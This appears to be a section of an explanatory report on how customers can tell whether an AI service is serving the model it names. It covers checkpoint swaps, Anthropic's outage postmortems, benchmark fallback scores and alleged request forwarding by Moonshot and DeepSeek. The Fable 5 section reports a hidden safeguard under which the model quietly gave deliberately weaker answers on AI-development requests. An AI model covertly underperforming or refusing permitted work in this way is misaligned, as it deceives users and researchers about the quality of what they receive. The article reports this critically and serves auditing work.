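### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

A developer can also replace a checkpoint between two tests without changing the name. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and an average of 22 steps.

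In May the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported 6 completions in 10 attempts. The model also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it had never completed in April, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI explained that it had tested a newer checkpoint in May, and warned that estimates of a model's capabilities can change with later iterations.

Without that explanation, a reader could not have inferred the change from the results on the first range, because two identical systems that complete 9 of 20 attempts between them will differ by three or more completions about 37 per cent of the time. A stored fingerprint would have been a better check, but few people could have collected one, because Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic could have made the change visible by giving each checkpoint its own identifier. Without separate identifiers, anyone who quotes a completion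 rate for "Mythos Preview" has to say which month it comes from.

### The two safeguards on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's answers in two ways. Fortune's first report on the restrictions distinguishes between them, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's figure for how often the first applied.

| | Cybersecurity and biology | Development of frontier AI models |
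| --- | --- | --- |
| Which model answered | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5, with its effectiveness deliberately limited |
| Whether the user saw a notice | Yes | No, until Anthropic changed this |
| How often it applied, according to Anthropic | In under 5% of sessions | To about 0.03% of traffic |

Some later reports confused the hidden safeguard with the visible filters, which switched requests to a less capable model. A second article in Fortune (2026), published a day after the first, describes the hidden safeguard as a silent downgrade to a less capable model. But the system card, as quoted in the first article, describes "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness", with Fable 5 itself still responding. Customers who triggered the hidden safeguard were therefore getting worse answers from the model they had asked for.

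The hidden safeguard became known because Anthropic had described it accurately in the system card, but there was no sign of it in the service's answers. Anthropic argued that enforcing the restriction this way avoided helping those most willing to break its terms. After an outcry from AI researchers, it said on 10 June that it would make the safeguard visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff", but it did not drop the restriction. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to abandon this category of refusals.

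An ordinary audit would probably have missed the hidden safeguard. If the safeguard affects 0.03 per cent of requests, even a perfect test that sends 200 typical requests and has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would flag it at most 10.5 per cent of the time. A verifier who suspected the safeguard could have sent only requests about training large models, but she would have needed a reference for how Fable 5 answers them without the safeguard, which customers did not have.

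#### What a score "with fallback" measures

The visible filters also complicate benchmark scores, because a score labelled "with fallback" measures the whole service, including the answers a second model gives when a filter blocks the first model.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and the filters catch 100 of them. Fable 5 gets 320 of the other 400 right. On the 100 flagged questions, its weights would have got 90 right, while Opus 4.8 gets 60. Without filters, the weights would score 410 out of 500, or 82 per cent. With the filters on, the score depends on how the tester treats the flagged questions:

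| Treatment of the flagged questions | Correct answers | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count the answers from Opus 4.8 (with fallback) | 380 of 500 | 76% |
| Count them as wrong | 320 of 500 | 64% |
| Leave them out | 320 of 400 | 80% |

None of the three scores is for Fable 5's weights on the full benchmark. The score with fallback is the best guide to what customers will get if their requests trigger the filters about as often as the benchmark does. Opus will answer a virologist's requests more often than the average user's, because they trigger the filters more often.

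The arrangement resembles partial substitution, except that Anthropic announces it and filters determine by subject which requests go to the second model. That model may therefore answer almost none of a history test but most of a biology test. A score with fallback also depends on which model is the fallback. By August, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 in that role, so a score from June is for a different pair of models from one measured in the autumn. To reproduce either score, a verifier needs to know both models and the filter version.

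### Anthropic's two accounts of degraded service

Anthropic has twice published detailed explanations of why customers were getting worse answers from models whose names had not changed.

#### August and September 2025

The first, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), describes three faults that overlapped.

| Fault | When | Models | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The service sent some requests to servers set up for an upcoming million-token context window | From 5 August; Anthropic began the fix on 4 September | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers, often several in a row |
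| Some servers had a wrong setting | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| New code for choosing tokens set off a hidden bug in other software | Late August to 12 September | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The most likely token sometimes disappeared from the candidates |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

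Routing was "sticky": follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. Some customers therefore had a bad session while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict each other. Stickiness also makes an audit harder. With 0.8 per cent of requests affected, the best possible test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would detect the fault at most 81 per cent of the time using 200 independently routed requests. If all 200 went to the same server, the limit would be 6 per cent, and only 20 per cent even in the worst hour.

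Re-running a benchmark would have done little to reveal the problem. If the affected answers scored ten points lower than usual, the average would have fallen by 1.6 points in the worst hour, and detecting that drop from a normal score of 80 per cent takes about 4,900 new questions. Anthropic reports that its own evaluations did not capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

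The stray characters would have been much easier to detect. A working model should almost never put Thai script into an answer to an ordinary English question, so a program that searched each answer for unexpected alphabets could have flagged the problem after very few cases. Anthropic has since added such a test to its release process.

The third fault was the hardest to reproduce. It appeared only with certain model configurations and when a machine was handling certain numbers of requests at once, and the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. Customers cannot control how many other requests share a machine with theirs. To fix the fault, Anthropic switched to a more exact method of finding the most likely tokens, which can slightly change which unlikely tokens remain eligible for selection. A sufficiently sensitive test could therefore distinguish the repaired service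 from the one customers used before August.

Because of these faults, an auditor who used Anthropic's own endpoint as the reference in late August could have flagged Amazon or Google even though they were serving the model correctly. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults affected only Anthropic's own service.

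Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic at first could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It was still adding to the list of affected models on 12 September, when it named Opus 3 in a notice in *Model output quality* (2025). The full explanation followed on 17 September.

#### March and April 2026

The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concerns changes to the software around the model:

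- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses made the program seem frozen. A message in the program explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the default.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the model kept losing track of why it had done things.
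- On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers.

Someone who used Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with the default settings would have gone through these configurations:

| Dates in 2026 | Default effort | Deletion bug | Word limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 4 March | High | No | No |
| 4 to 25 March | Medium | No | No |
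| 26 March to 6 April | Medium | Yes | No |
| 7 to 9 April | High | Yes | No |
| 10 to 15 April | High | No | No |
| 16 to 19 April | High | No | Yes |
| From 20 April | High | No | No |

That makes five combinations in under seven weeks, all under the name Opus 4.6. Anthropic also mentions other prompt changes in April, so the number may be higher. The API was unaffected, so these changes don't contradict Anthropic's promise that a model ID always refers to one fixed snapshot, and a verifier who sent test questions directly to the API would not have detected them.

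A customer would have had to test Claude Code itself. Even then, tasks run without a break would never have triggered the deletion bug, which appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. Anthropic's reviewers and automated tests missed the bug, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. The word limits had passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of evaluations found a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation. If that means a fall from 80 to 77 per cent, a customer would need about 1,400 fresh questions to detect it.

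Both accounts come from the company whose service was at fault, and outsiders cannot check its claim that it never degrades its models on purpose. Still, the accounts show that a customer can correctly report a decline in quality even when the model's name and weights have not changed.

### Requests passed to another company's model

An early accusation of outright substitution concerned Reflection 70B. Matt Shumer, the head of a small writing-software company, released it in September 2024, calling it the best open-weight model in the world. Outside testers could not reproduce the advertised scores with the downloadable weights. Shumer then offered access to a hosted version, which did better, but users noticed signs that it was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, denied serving any other provider's model and later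 attributed some of the scores to a bug in the evaluation code. The discrepancy came out within days because anyone could compare the downloadable weights with the hosted version.

Two years later, Anthropic made a similar accusation against two much larger companies. Its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, alleged that Moonshot AI had silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude and shown them the answers as if they came from Kimi. It made the same allegation about DeepSeek and its models. According to Anthropic, both companies also saved the exchanges and used them for distillation without its permission.

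Anthropic describes almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot customers over ten days, most of which went to Anthropic's Opus models through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. In one of its examples, an engineer at a Chinese state-owned enterprise revealed internal code and working passwords while using what they took to be Kimi. Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek searched incoming requests for text that identifies coding agents such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and forwarded the requests of some users of these agents to Opus. It attributes 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July to DeepSeek's distillation, but does not say how many were forwarded customer requests.

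Anthropic could see the requests that reached it and the answers it returned, but not the screens of Kimi's users. Moonshot might have been forwarding a user's conversation to Claude live, or replaying a stored copy to produce training data. Anthropic accuses the electronics company Xiaomi only of replaying conversations, and found no sign that Xiaomi's users received Claude's answers, but it does not explain how it told the two cases apart. One way would be to look at the user's next message. If Claude had suggested a particular change to a program and the user replied that this change had failed, the user must have seen Claude's answer. Publishing a few such exchanges, with private details removed, would make the accusation against Moonshot much easier to assess.

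NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Moonshot declined to comment and that DeepSeek did not respond outside business hours. It cites no independent confirmation, and it notes that Anthropic competes with these companies and is preparing to sell shares to the public. China's commerce ministry had recently rejected American accusations of large-scale distillation as having "no factual or legal basis". *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers in July had also criticised the lack of evidence for US claims that Moonshot had copied a Claude model to build Kimi K3. Those disputes are about how the companies trained their models, and a company could be innocent of that charge but guilty of secretly routing user requests through Claude, or the reverse.

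Customers can test the routing claim, at least for future requests, because both companies publish weights. To check for the alleged DeepSeek rule, a verifier could send the same programming tasks to DeepSeek's service and to a local copy of the model, with and without the text that identifies a coding agent. If the service matched the local copy only when that text was absent, the text would be changing how the service handles the request as well as what the prompt says. The verifier would need several accounts, since DeepSeek allegedly forwarded only some users' requests. An audit that asks short everyday questions, such as Parikh's, would not trigger the rule.

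This case also doesn't fit the motive that most audits assume, which is to pass off a weaker, cheaper model as an expensive one. *KBF*'s method is less reliable when the hidden model is the stronger, more expensive one. A benchmark would help even less if the customer checked only for low scores, because an endpoint that secretly used Opus might score higher than the model she was paying for.
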